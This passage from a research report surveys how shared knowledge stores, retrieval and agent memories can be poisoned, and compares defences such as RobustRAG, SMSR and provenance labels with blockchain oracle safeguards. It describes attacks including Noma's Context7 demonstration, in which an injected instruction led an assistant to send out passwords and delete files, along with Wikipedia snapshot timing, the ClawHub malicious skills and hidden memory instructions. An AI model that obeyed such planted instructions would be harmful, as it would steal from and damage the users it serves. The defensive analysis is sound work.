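The maintainers do not appear to have answered Shmueli publicly. DepScope's *@aisuite/chub* lists version 0.1.4 of the program, the next version after the one Shmueli tested, but does not describe what changed, so it is unclear whether Context Hub now checks documents for hostile content.

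A month earlier, the security company Noma had found a comparable flaw in Context7, a documentation service from Upstash. Context7 let the maintainers of a software library add custom instructions for AI assistants, and did not filter them. An attacker could register a fake library with hostile instructions and wait for an agent to look it up. In Noma's demonstration, the assistant searched for files containing passwords and keys, sent their contents to the attacker, and then deleted local files, supposedly to clean up.

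Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Noma disclosed the flaw to Upstash on 18 February 2026 and that Upstash deployed a fix on 23 February. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates the flaw medium severity. SC Media reports no evidence that anyone used it in a real attack. Noma also warned that attackers can inflate the popularity rankings and trust scores that make a library look credible. This resembles the Nostra theft, in which a price tracker apparently relied on a new trading pool because of its reported size.

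### cq and its knowledge units

Context Hub distributes documents that people submit. The company Mozilla.ai began building cq in March 2026 to share what agents find out for themselves. Its launch post, *cq* (2026), gives the example of an agent that discovers how Stripe's API responds when a program sends too many requests. Stripe returns a code that normally means success and puts the error in the body of the reply. The agent saves this, and other agents can then write correct code on the first attempt.

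cq stores each lesson as a knowledge unit, a short structured record with a summary, an explanation and a recommended action. It also has subject tags and a confidence score. An agent uses cq in four ways:

- Query: before unfamiliar work, it searches for units with matching tags.
- Propose: when it learns something new, it submits a unit, which starts with a confidence of 0.5.
- Confirm: if a unit proves useful, it says so, and the confidence rises.
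- Flag: if a unit is wrong or out of date, it reports this, and the confidence falls.

*Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026) plans three tiers. New units go into a local store on one machine. A reviewer can approve them for an organisation's store, and after further review they can enter a public commons that any agent may read. The original stays in place, so an organisation does not lose a useful unit if the public reviewers reject it.

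This design addresses several of the problems described in earlier sections. Wilson wants agents to gain trust through confirmations from varied sources, and Mozilla.ai's *Architecture* document gives more weight to three agents from three independent organisations than to 800 agents from two, following the same logic as the effective number. The design would also record which model family each confirmation came from, so that readers can see whether all the support came from copies of one model.

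Much of this did not yet exist when the developer of another knowledge store, Commonplace, examined the code. The resulting review, also titled *cq*, found a working approval process but little of the planned protection against poisoning. cq exchange, a version that Mozilla.ai hosts, has since added a limited public tier:

| Safeguard | Plan | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A person approves every promotion to a wider tier | Units in the organisation's store stay hidden from normal searches until a person approves them |
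| Confidence | Confirmations from varied, independent sources count for more | Every confirmation adds 0.1 and every flag subtracts 0.15 |
| Automated filters | Software checks for personal data and hostile instructions | The code inspected for proposals and queries did not call any filter |
| Identity | Contributors can be traced to the organisations that run them | Users have access keys, but the planned identity system is missing |
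| Public commons | Outsiders nominate units and reviewers select them | Mozilla.ai staff choose the contents |

With the simple scoring rule, five confirmations raise a new unit's confidence from 0.5 to 1.0. Its confidence rises as long as more than 60% of the agents that respond confirm it. cq ranks search results by relevance multiplied by confidence, so confirmed units appear higher and more agents see them.

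An agent may confirm bad advice without knowing it is bad. Suppose a unit recommends a helper package for identity-client, and the package works as described but also copies passwords. The agent's program runs, so the agent confirms the unit. Five agents could do this without any of them checking the package. Their confirmations show that the advice worked, which is weak evidence that it was safe. An attacker could also supply false confirmations through fake identities.

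Human review should catch some of these entries, but a reviewer sees only a short tip. According to the code review, a unit doesn't keep the session it came from or the evidence behind it, so a reviewer usually can't trace the claim. Wilson accepts this limit, writing that "No reviewer can reproduce the agent's runtime conditions." Reviewers can judge whether an entry looks correct and safe, but don't verify what the agent observed. They would find it hard to reject Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' false records on that basis, because those records followed the conventions of their knowledge graph.

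Mozilla.ai later added a checklist called VIBE, which it describes in *First Line of Defense for cq*. When a developer asks the agent to review a session for useful lessons, the agent first classifies each candidate as clean, a minor concern or a serious problem. It suggests safer wording for candidates with serious problems, and the developer decides what to save. The checklist is mainly meant to stop people from accidentally sharing passwords, personal data or details of internal systems. Mozilla.ai warns that developers may approve entries too readily because they trust automated suggestions, especially under a deadline, and that the checklist does not replace filters on the server.

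For now, restrictions on who can contribute protect the public part of cq better than its scoring does. In *cq exchange*, Mozilla.ai says that people outside the company cannot yet nominate or add public entries, so an attacker would have to compromise Mozilla.ai or deceive its staff. This protection will weaken when the company opens the public part to outside contributions, which it says it must do to keep the contents relevant.

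Wilson also warns that if agents all adopt the same practices, they may stop looking for alternatives. This can happen with correct entries as well as false ones, and review does not prevent it.

Little is known about how widely people use cq. The only adoption figure Mozilla.ai gives is more than 1,100 GitHub stars. The sample unit in cq's documentation uses invented figures of 847 confirmations from 312 organisations. There appear to be no reports of abuse, but a store with few users and no public contributions would not attract many attackers. Techstrong IT reports that some developers doubt the planned safeguards will be enough.

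### Wikipedia edits timed to a snapshot

Developers train models on copies of Wikipedia and the open web, and many chatbots also search the live web while answering. A false statement in a training copy can affect a model for as long as people use that model, while one on a live page can affect answers only until somebody corrects the page or the search engine drops it.

Wikipedia's editors often reverse vandalism within minutes. In early 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker could still get false claims into training data. Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its articles on a schedule, and developers use these snapshots for training. Suppose an attacker inserts a false claim at 14:58, Wikipedia copies the article at 15:00, and an editor removes the claim at 15:10. The claim stays in the snapshot permanently,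 even though it was in the live article for only 12 minutes.

The attack depends on knowing when the software will reach a given article. The researchers found that it copied articles in a predictable order, so they could predict the time from earlier snapshots. They estimated from the accuracy of these predictions and the speed at which editors reverse changes that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of articles, the figure that Zou and colleagues cite. They did not vandalise any articles. They suggested copying articles in random order, or leaving out recent edits until editors had had time to check them.

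Price oracles that record a market price at a predictable time have the same weakness. An attacker needs to distort the price only at that time, and everyone who relies on the oracle still uses the distorted price after the market has recovered.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claim that someone has poisoned the web for chatbots concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers but published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, so some researchers suspected that the articles were meant mainly for software that collects text for AI models. They call this tactic LLM grooming.

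In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It gave each chatbot three prompts about each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request written as if from someone who wanted to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of the 450 responses, debunked it in 48% and gave no useful answer in the rest. They linked to articles from the network in 56 responses.

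Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 responses. Only 5% repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. These references appeared mainly when the chatbots answered questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers therefore blamed data voids, subjects on which a search finds little except weak sources.

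The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the audits used different questions and chatbots. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and two of its three question styles invited a false answer. Its 33% is reasonable evidence of what can happen with such questions, but a poor estimate of how often ordinary users see Pravda's claims. The second audit had only 13 questions, so a different selection could have changed its result considerably.

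The explanations are also compatible, because a publisher can deliberately fill a gap that reliable sources have left. This fits the experiments on document collections, in which false passages did best when correct ones were scarce. Neither audit could show what the network's owners intended or whether its articles had influenced the models' training. A link in an answer shows only that the chatbot found the article in a live search.

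The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested a complete data void in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026). Germain posted an article on a personal website with an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not fooled. No other page discussed the subject, so nothing contradicted the article.

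Search access can make chatbots more likely to repeat false claims. In NewsGuard's regular audit, leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions about false news claims in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Not all of these claims were planted for chatbots, but the change suggests that models with search access often answer from a weak source rather than decline.

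### Demonstrations and real incidents

There appears to be no public record of an attack in which a false entry in a shared knowledge store led many agents to cause harm. Shmueli's test, the attack on Slack AI and the exploit of the Context7 flaw were demonstrations. The incident with Amazon's outdated wiki page was real, but it was an accident and involved one engineer. Chatbots have repeated the Pravda articles, but neither audit measured what readers then believed or did.

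The closest known case is an attack on ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the agent OpenClaw. The security company Koi Security reported in *ClawHavoc* (2026) that 341 of the 2,857 skills it examined were malicious, 335 of them from a single campaign. The attackers disguised these skills as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trading aids, and included instructions for users to install extra software that in many cases stole passwords. They had therefore corrupted a store that many agents read. But Koi did not establish how many people installed the malware, and the attack often relied on a person following the instructions rather than an agent acting alone. The attackers also planted hundreds of entries, so the case does not show how far a single entry can spread.

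Companies have also tried to influence agent memories for profit. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026), Microsoft described web pages with buttons that offered to summarise an article with an AI assistant, but also passed the assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies. Researchers had already tested this technique in the laboratory, and these companies used it in practice. However, it targets each user's private memory separately, and Microsoft did not measure how often the assistants followed the instructions.

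The lack of a confirmed fleet-wide attack is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Context Hub and cq are new, so attackers have had little time to exploit them. Such an attack could also be hard to recognise. A company that finds a malicious package on its machines may never learn that its agents all got the package's name from the same document, unless it kept a record of what they read.

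## Checking and combining claims before agents rely on them

Defences can check an entry when someone writes it, when a search retrieves it, or just before an agent acts on it. Some compare the entry with other evidence, and others check who wrote it. Comparison fails when most of the available evidence is false or comes from one source, and knowing who wrote an entry does not show whether it is true.

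### Voting over retrieved documents

Ordinary retrieval puts all the passages into one prompt, where a single false passage can change how the model treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. RobustRAG was the first defence against poisoned passages with a mathematical guarantee.

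Suppose an agent asks for the latest version of identity-client. The search returns ten passages, two of them poisoned, and the model gives these answers:

| Passages | Answer from each passage alone |
|---|---|
| 6 honest | 4.2.0 |
| 1 honest but outdated | 4.1.9 |
| 1 honest but off the subject | "I don't know" |
| 2 poisoned | 99.0.1 |

Version 4.2.0 wins with six votes. Among the eight honest passages, it leads the next answer by five votes. The attacker can add at most two votes to any rival, so 4.2.0 wins whatever the poisoned passages contain. In general, an answer is safe if its lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of poisoned ones. This holds even against an attacker who knows the question, the model and every detail of the defence.

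If the attacker controls six of the ten passages, 99.0.1 gets six votes and the other four passages cannot outvote it. Voting can also fail with far fewer poisoned passages, because passages that don't address the question cast no vote. If two of the ten are poisoned and only one of the other eight mentions the version, the poisoned answer wins by two votes to one.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on small models with ten passages from Google Search, one of them poisoned. Whatever the attacker wrote, RobustRAG guaranteed correct answers to up to 71% of multiple-choice questions and between 26% and 38% of questions with short free-text answers. Actual attacks succeeded much less often than the guarantee allows, on at most 15% of short-answer questions, compared with 37% to 97% without the defence. The guarantee disappeared when half of the passages were false. This helps explain why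 RobustRAG only halved PoisonedRAG's success rate in the 2025 benchmark, where almost all the retrieved passages were false.

Free-text answers need an extra step because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. With the default settings for short answers, a keyword needs to appear in only two of ten answers. This threshold stops one poisoned passage, but two could get 99.0.1 onto the keyword list. The model would then choose between it and 4.2.0 from a list that doesn't show how many answers supported each. A higher threshold would prevent this but would also discard correct facts that only a few passages mention.

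Answering from ten passages separately takes ten model calls. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, counts this as ten times the computation. But Xiang and colleagues found that responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as usual, because each call processes only one short passage.

### Successors to RobustRAG

Reducing answers to keywords loses information, which matters most in long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the separate answers only to choose passages. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the main model reads those passages in full. In the identity-client example, this set would contain the six passages that support 4.2.0.

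When two sets of passages are equally large, ReliabilityRAG picks the one whose passages the search engine ranked higher. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have become more resistant to ranking manipulation over two decades. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on ranking because attackers can influence it. The tie-break therefore makes more sense for web search than for a company's own knowledge base, where the ranking may depend only on similarity to the question.

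With a perfect contradiction detector, ReliabilityRAG would remove all false passages as long as they were a minority. The proof that allows for some detection errors covers attackers who control up to a fifth of the passages, and the chance of success approaches certainty only as the number of passages grows. The detector that Shen and colleagues used was right about 91% of the time on an ordinary test and 70% on one with deliberately difficult examples. When GPT-4o-mini was used to write biographies, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100 without an attack and 78 when the top-ranked passage was malicious, compared with 61 and 60 for RobustRAG.

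*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of passages instead of single ones. It converts each group into a point in space and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the points. This requires most groups to be free of false passages. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. Two false passages leave 28 clean pairs, which is a majority, but three leave only 21. In one test with a fifth of the passages poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and the system answered correctly 71% of the time.

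PRA-RAG limits how far false passages can move the combined point, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting answer is true, because two statements that differ only in a version number may lie very close together. Tan and colleagues say that honest and false passages need not be clearly separated, yet their argument that the chosen group is clean assumes that they are.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a median to many dimensions. It measures how each passage changes a separate model's internal state when that model reads the question. It then subtracts the change common to all the passages, finds the geometric median of what remains (the point with the smallest total distance to the rest), and drops the passages that lie far from it. The paper's proof assumes, without showing, that false passages lie far from honest ones.

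When one passage in ten was false, RAGSentinel cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA from 60% to 9% with the small model Mistral-7B, while RobustRAG cut it to 30%. Quan and colleagues also designed three attacks for attackers who knew the full procedure but could not query the separate model. These raised the success rate only slightly, for example from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. Once four or more of the ten passages were false, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. RAGSentinel took about twice as long as ordinary retrieval, a third of the time RobustRAG needed. It can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. With Llama 3.1 8B on MS-MARCO, correct answers fell from 86% to 72%.

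All of these methods treat agreement as a sign of truth. *GuardRAG* (2026) instead groups similar passages and removes groups that look coordinated. The paper acknowledges that honest passages can also be similar, and that a few false passages may form no visible pattern. Neither approach can tell from the wording alone whether agreement is good evidence, because six passages that agree may be six separate observations, six copies of one outdated page, or the work of one attacker.

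*ShieldRAG* (2026) filters the passages, drafts several candidate answers, and searches again for evidence about each one. It resisted attackers who knew how its filter worked, but its tests did not include attackers who adjusted their text after seeing the final answers or who also poisoned the results of the second search.

### Validating sources across organisations

*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, WWW conference, 2026) presents SecureCollaRAG, a system that scores the credibility of documents that agents receive from several sources. It calculates the scores with a graph neural network, a model that learns from the links between items. It is designed to tolerate Byzantine parties and to work when honest parties hold different kinds of data.

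Lies are harder to identify when parties have different data. The team that maintains identity-client may be the only party that knows its latest version, so a rule that distrusts isolated claims would penalise that team for being right. Making exceptions for specialists would help liars who pretend to be specialists. Any Byzantine-tolerant system can also tolerate only a limited number of liars, such as ten of the 31 nodes on Chainlink's ether feed. A credibility score does not remove this limit, since colluding liars can vouch for one another.

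### A certified defence for agent memory

Zhurekbay and colleagues point out that RobustRAG and the four other defences they tested all act after the false document has entered the store. In a memory that agents write to, false entries can also arrive through normal use. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) proposes two layers of defence for this case.

The first check is a signing service, which uses a secret key to attach a code to each new entry. The memory ignores entries without a valid code, so someone who breaks into the database but lacks the key cannot add anything that agents will read. In a test with 15 questions about an invented company's policies, such attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time without the check and never with it.

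The second layer is for attackers who write through the normal route and therefore get valid signatures:

1. Retrieve: the software finds the 20 signed entries most relevant to the question.
2. Sample: it draws five of them at random, and the model answers from those five. It does this five times.
3. Label: a second model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither.
4. Vote: the system returns an answer that has the most common label.

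Sharma certifies an upper limit on the chance that most of the five labels are malicious. If one of the 20 entries is false, it has a 5 in 20 chance of appearing in each sample. The attacker wins a majority only if it appears in at least three of the five samples, which has a probability of 10.4%. This calculation assumes the worst case, in which every sample containing the false entry produces a malicious label.

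| False entries among the 20 | Chance that a sample contains at least one | Certified limit on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% |

To keep the limit at or below 10%, the system would have to retrieve 21 entries if one is false, 39 if two are, and 57 if three are. In 450 trials with one false entry among 20, the attack succeeded 8% of the time. In a small memory with ten true entries, it succeeded 38% of the time with one false entry and 93% with three. Sharma also ran a more realistic attack, in which the attacker talked to the agent and the agent itself wrote the false entry. The two layers cut that attack's success rate from 65% to 5%.

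The certificate does not guarantee a correct answer. If only one of the 20 entries contains the right answer, that entry also appears in only a quarter of the samples, so most of the model's replies may be "I don't know". On ordinary questions, the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 85%. Each question also took ten model calls instead of one.

The labelling step is the weakest part of the design. Each test question came with a known right answer and a known false one, which a deployed system would not have. If the second model could identify false answers without this information, the system could reject them and would not need a vote. The certificate also does not account for ties, which can occur when there are two malicious labels and two correct ones.

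Labels help group answers that mean the same thing. False answers based on the same entry tend to repeat the same sentence, while honest answers vary in wording, so a vote that counts identical sentences favours the attacker. In one run of the 15 questions, the attack won 93% of the time when Sharma counted identical sentences and 13% when Sharma counted labels.

A simpler method ignores the memory whenever the memory changes the model's answer. It did slightly better against a single false entry, with the attack succeeding 3.8% of the time, but it has no guarantee. It would presumably also discard many true private facts, since those would also change the model's answer.

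### Signatures and the authority of an entry

A signature on an entry shows who approved it but doesn't guarantee that the entry is true. In Sharma's tests, attackers with valid signatures succeeded at least 93% of the time when the signature check was the only defence.

Knowing where an entry came from can nevertheless limit what it may cause. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, labels each entry according to the channel through which it arrived: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. Software outside the model assigns the label and ignores what the text claims about itself. An untrusted entry may inform an answer, but it may not decide a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings. Three rules stop an attacker from getting rid of the label:

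- Summaries: a note that an agent writes from untrusted text stays untrusted, however the agent words it.
- Tool results: if untrusted text goes into a trusted tool, the result is untrusted.
- Confirmation: repetition does not count. An untrusted value can decide an action only if two independent trusted parties confirm it or the user approves that exact action.

This addresses the problem Kwon demonstrated, in which memory software turned a user's remark into a plain statement of fact. Rewriting the text does not affect a label stored outside it. When Louck added the scheme to Mem0, one of the products Kwon tested, the attack's success rate fell from 50% to zero. If installing software counted as a consequential action, an agent might still report 99.0.1 as the latest version of identity-client, but it could not install that version based on that entry alone.

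Louck checked the scheme's logic with a program that explores every state a system can reach. With three memory entries, at most two sessions and two required confirmations, there were 3,270 states, and no untrusted entry caused a forbidden action in any of them. When Louck made the decision depend on an entry's text or on a record of what the agent derived it from, the program found that a stored untrusted entry could cause a forbidden action if the agent reworded it before acting on it. The program also confirmed that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck used an argument by hand, not the program, to extend this result to any number of entries and sessions.

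The proofs assume that the labels are correct. An attacker who takes over a trusted tool gets trusted labels, so Louck requires confirmation from two independent parties.

On eight models, attacks that disguised an entry's origin succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 47% of the time against one that tracked which entries the agent had derived from others. They never succeeded against Louck's scheme, even when attackers knew how it worked and wrote fake confirmations into the poisoned text. A fixed rule that ignores the text should produce this result, so the tests mainly confirm that the software applies the rule correctly. The check takes about a millionth of a second and needs no extra model call. The main drawback is that users must approve legitimate actions that lack two confirmations. When Louck removed the option of confirmation, the agents completed 77% of tasks, down from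 96%.

Louck's guarantee does not cover biased answers or memory shared between agents. The shared-memory exclusion matters most for a fleet of agents, because the protection fails if agent A saves a note from an untrusted page and agent B's software labels it as coming from a trusted colleague.

### Reputation, fake identities and confirmations

A store can also give more weight to writers whose earlier entries proved reliable. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) does this for agents that share a memory on one user's machine. In the tests, each agent started with a trust score of 0.67, which rose with consistent entries and fell with contradictory or suspicious ones. The system blocks writes from agents with scores below 0.3. In a simulation with ten agents, the honest agents reached about 0.95, while one that wrote false entries from the start fell to 0.05.

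An attacker can behave well at first to gain trust. In another simulation, an agent wrote normally for 100 operations and then began adding contradictory entries. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.25, low enough for the system to block it. But an attacker may need only one false entry, and the memory would store that entry with the high score its writer had at the time. The score also falls only if something detects the false entries, and a check for contradictions would miss a false entry about a library that no other entry mentions.

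One person can also create many identities (a Sybil attack). If a blocked agent could return under a new name, it would start again at 0.67, well above the limit for writing. The owner of a private machine decides which agents to connect, but a public store has to make new identities hard to create or tie them to known organisations, as cq plans to do. Louck's scheme avoids the problem by counting only confirmations from parties that are already trusted.

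Even confirmations from real, honest agents may be weak evidence. A confirmation is evidence only to the extent that agents confirm true entries more often than false ones. Suppose agents that have read an entry confirm it 95% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false. Each confirmation then multiplies the odds that the entry is true by 95/90, or about 1.06, and five of them multiply the odds by about 1.3. Suppose instead that one agent checks the library's official release page, and that this check confirms 95% of true entries and 5% of false ones. That single confirmation multiplies the odds by 19, as much as about 55 of the others.

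This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the agents make their mistakes independently. If the agents are copies of one model, confirmations after the first may add almost no evidence. A store should therefore record what each agent checked, and should not count an agent as confirming an entry if it only read it.

### Sources combined into an interval

A median always produces a number, even when the sources are far apart. Park, Bastani and Kim (2022), in *ACon²*, designed an oracle that can instead report that its sources don't agree. It works in three steps:

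1. Predict: for each source, the software calculates a range of plausible prices from the source's past data. If the range keeps missing the prices that follow, the software widens it.
2. Combine: with K sources, of which an attacker may control up to β, the software keeps every price that lies in at least K − β of the ranges.
3. Report: it publishes the prices that remain. If none remain, the sources have no consensus.

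Suppose there are three sources and an attacker may control one of them, so a price must lie in at least two ranges:

| Source A | Source B | Source C | Published result | Median of the midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 to 1,010 | 995 to 1,015 | 1,180 to 1,220 | 995 to 1,010 | 1,005 |
| 990 to 1,010 | 1,080 to 1,120 | 1,180 to 1,220 | No consensus | 1,100 |

The median in the second row, 1,100, is an implausible price according to two of the three sources, but a contract that received only the median could not detect this.

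Park and colleagues prove that the published range misses the true price at about the rate the operator chose, even if prices change unpredictably and up to β sources report false prices. The proof assumes that prices at each honest source follow the same distribution as the true price. As with the median, sources that rely on the same exchange can fail together, and the published range may then be narrow and miss the true price.

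A test of ACon² used the prices of INV, a token that an attacker manipulated on the exchange SushiSwap in April 2022 to exploit the lending platform Inverse Finance. Chainlink had no price feed for INV, and Inverse Finance averaged the price over a period too short to smooth out the manipulation. ACon² returned an empty range after the price jumped. A lending contract could have responded by pausing new loans.

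### Reported disagreement in a knowledge store

A knowledge store could do something similar by publishing competing claims with their sources instead of a single answer. For identity-client, it might return "4.2.0, from the official release page" and "99.0.1, from one recent submission", and mark the version as disputed. An agent drafting an answer could mention both. An agent about to install the library could stay on its current version or check the release page. Agents would know about the dispute before they acted, which would give the fleet a chance to avoid a joint failure.

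The store would first have to detect the conflict. It can compare two prices numerically, but whether two sentences conflict may depend on context. For example, two entries that disagree about whether a function is safe may both be true if they describe different versions of a library. Contradiction detectors like the one in ReliabilityRAG make more mistakes on difficult text, and an attacker can choose the text. A false entry would create no conflict if no other entry covered its subject. The store could mark it as having a single source, but so do many true entries in a private knowledge base.

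Attackers could also create disputes on purpose. If one contradictory submission were enough to mark an entry as disputed, an attacker could stop agents from acting on any entry in the store. ACon² limits this by requiring agreement from only K − β sources, so β liars cannot prevent a consensus when the honest sources' ranges have a price in common. A knowledge store could similarly ignore objections from fewer than β + 1 independent sources, but it would then also ignore a single honest objector who is right.

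The agents would also need to respond sensibly when a claim is disputed. Kwon's tests are encouraging, since most models became cautious when a claim was worded as a rumour. But memory software can remove such wording, so the store would have to record the dispute separately from the text, as Louck does with a claim's origin. If every agent runs on the same model, they may also all settle the dispute the same way. A firm rule, such as requiring a check at the source before any installation, would be safer than letting each agent decide.

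### Where the defences act

The table arranges the main defences by the stages of the pipeline from source to action:

| Defence | Stage | Main weakness | Attackers who know the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperLocalMemory | Reporter | Good behaviour before an attack, and new identities | Simulated only as an agent that first builds up trust |
| ACon² | Aggregation | More than β corrupted sources | The proof covers them |
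| SMSR | Published entry and retrieval | Several false entries with valid signatures | The certificate covers any text, but Sharma did not test attempts to fool the labelling model |
| RobustRAG | Retrieval | Too few honest passages that address the question | The proof covers them |
| ReliabilityRAG | Retrieval | Contradictions that the detector misses | The proof covers them if the detector's errors stay within limits |
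| PRA-RAG | Retrieval | Too few clean groups of passages | Tan and colleagues assume only that attackers know the search model |
| RAGSentinel | Retrieval | False passages that resemble honest ones internally | Tested, but without access to the separate model |
| ShieldRAG | Retrieval | False evidence in the second search | Tested against attackers who knew the filter |
| Louck's scheme | Published entry and action | Wrong labels, and trusted parties that are not independent | Tested with forged confirmations |

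None of these defences acts on the web page or document where a claim originates. Most retrieval-stage defences need several honest passages on the same question, which an open collection may have but a company's own records often lack. Voting doesn't help when a fact has only one record, such as the latest version of identity-client, because there are no other records to compare. In that case, it is more useful to restrict who can write the record and to check it against the package registry before anything is installed.

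## Limiting the damage from a bad entry

Some false entries will get past every check. The harm then depends on how many agents read the entry, what it can make them do, and how completely the store's owner can remove it. Blockchain platforms and large software networks have tools for limiting such harm, each at some cost, usually delay. Most of these tools have a counterpart for knowledge stores, but few of the counterparts appear to have been through any test:

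| Existing tool | Counterpart in a knowledge store | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Average over time | Waiting period before agents can read a new entry | Proposal only |
| Limit on price moves | Extra review of unusually large changes | Proposal only |
| Cap on borrowing | Limit on what retrieved text may trigger | Louck's tests, on one agent at a time |
| Dispute period | Time to challenge an entry before it takes effect | Proposal only |
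| Second price feed | Second source before a risky action | Kwon's small test with a staff directory |
| Staged release of software | Release of an entry to a few agents first | Proposal only |

### Averages over time

A time-weighted average price (TWAP) is the mean of a price over a period, weighted by how long each price lasted. Uniswap's *Oracles* explains how a trading pool can supply one cheaply. The pool keeps a running total of each price multiplied by the number of seconds it lasted. A lending contract reads the total at the start and end of the period, subtracts the first reading from the second, and divides by the length of the period.

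Most platforms average prices over a 30-minute window, according to *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake* (Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister, 2022). Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, so the window covers 150 blocks. Suppose a token is worth $100 and an attacker raises its price to $1,000 for one block. A contract that used the latest price would overvalue the token tenfold. The 30-minute mean would be (149 × $100 + $1,000) / 150, or $106.

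Newer Uniswap pools use the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of prices and so reduces the effect of one extreme value. In the same example it gives $101.55. To raise the average by 20%, which Adams and colleagues take as enough to make a typical loan profitable to abandon, the attacker would need these prices:

| Blocks with a false price | Price needed with an ordinary mean | Price needed with a geometric mean |
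|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,100 | Over $70 trillion |
| 10 | $400 | $1,541 |
| 30 | $200 | $249 |

In September 2022, a one-block attack of this size on a large pool for ether and the dollar token USDC would have required a trade of about $709 billion. Keeping the false price for a second block would have reduced that to $978 million. Adams and colleagues work for the company that develops Uniswap, but they describe a weakness in its oracle. The defence depends on other traders pushing the price back at the attacker's expense. On Ethereum, a participant called a validator assembles each block and knows in advance when its turns will come. A validator with consecutive turns can distort the price in one block and restore it in a later one before anyone else trades, so it loses only the trading fees. Adams and colleagues estimate that someone with a tenth of all validators would get three turns in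 a row 181 times a month.

Lengthening the window raises the cost of an attack, but not always in proportion. Uniswap describes the relation as roughly linear, assuming the attacker distorts the price in every block. *TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) describes a cheaper attack on the ordinary mean that distorts a single block. Under the formula for a constant-product pool with $1 million on the dollar side, doubling the 30-minute mean costs about $18.2 million through 150 small distortions and $10.4 million through one large one. For a 20% rise, the small distortions are cheaper, at $1.2 million against $3.7 million.

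A long window also makes the average slow to reflect real price changes. If the token's true price suddenly falls from $100 to $50, the 30-minute mean is still $95 three minutes later. On a platform that lends up to 75% of the value of collateral, anyone can then buy a token for $50, borrow $71.25 against it and default, without manipulating the price. *Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) estimates the median price over two windows of different lengths and combines the results to reduce this delay. In tests on past prices, this method cut the delay by 49% and the average error by 15% compared with a TWAP.

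The counterpart in a knowledge store is a waiting period, such as 24 hours before agents can read a new entry. Carlini and colleagues suggested a similar delay for copies of Wikipedia. Unlike an average, which dilutes a false price, a waiting period leaves the entry for identity-client 99.0.1 as false as before, so it helps only if somebody examines the entry in the meantime. It also delays corrections. If version 4.2.0 has a security flaw and 4.2.1 repairs it, agents go on installing the flawed version for another day.

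### Limits on price moves

An oracle can also cap the price change that each update counts toward the average. Adams and colleagues propose a cap of about 2.5 times. An attacker would then need to control at least 30 of the 150 blocks to shift the average by 20%, but the average would also take longer to reflect a real crash.

A different kind of limit, a minimum price, caused losses when the cryptocurrency LUNA collapsed in May 2022. Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol* reports that Chainlink's price feed for LUNA had a built-in minimum of $0.10. According to the lending platform Venus Protocol, the feed reached its minimum at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May and stopped at $0.107, while the market price kept falling. Venus says it noticed the gap four hours later, when LUNA traded at about $0.01, and paused the platform at about 15:15.

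In those six hours, anyone could buy LUNA at the market price and borrow against it at the frozen one. At a market price of $0.01, $100 of LUNA would have counted as $1,070 of collateral. Venus first estimated its shortfall at about $14.2 million. Another lending platform, Blizz Finance, lost all its users' deposits, around $8.3 million, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt*. Somebody had once assumed the price could not fall below the minimum, and the contracts had no instructions for when it did.

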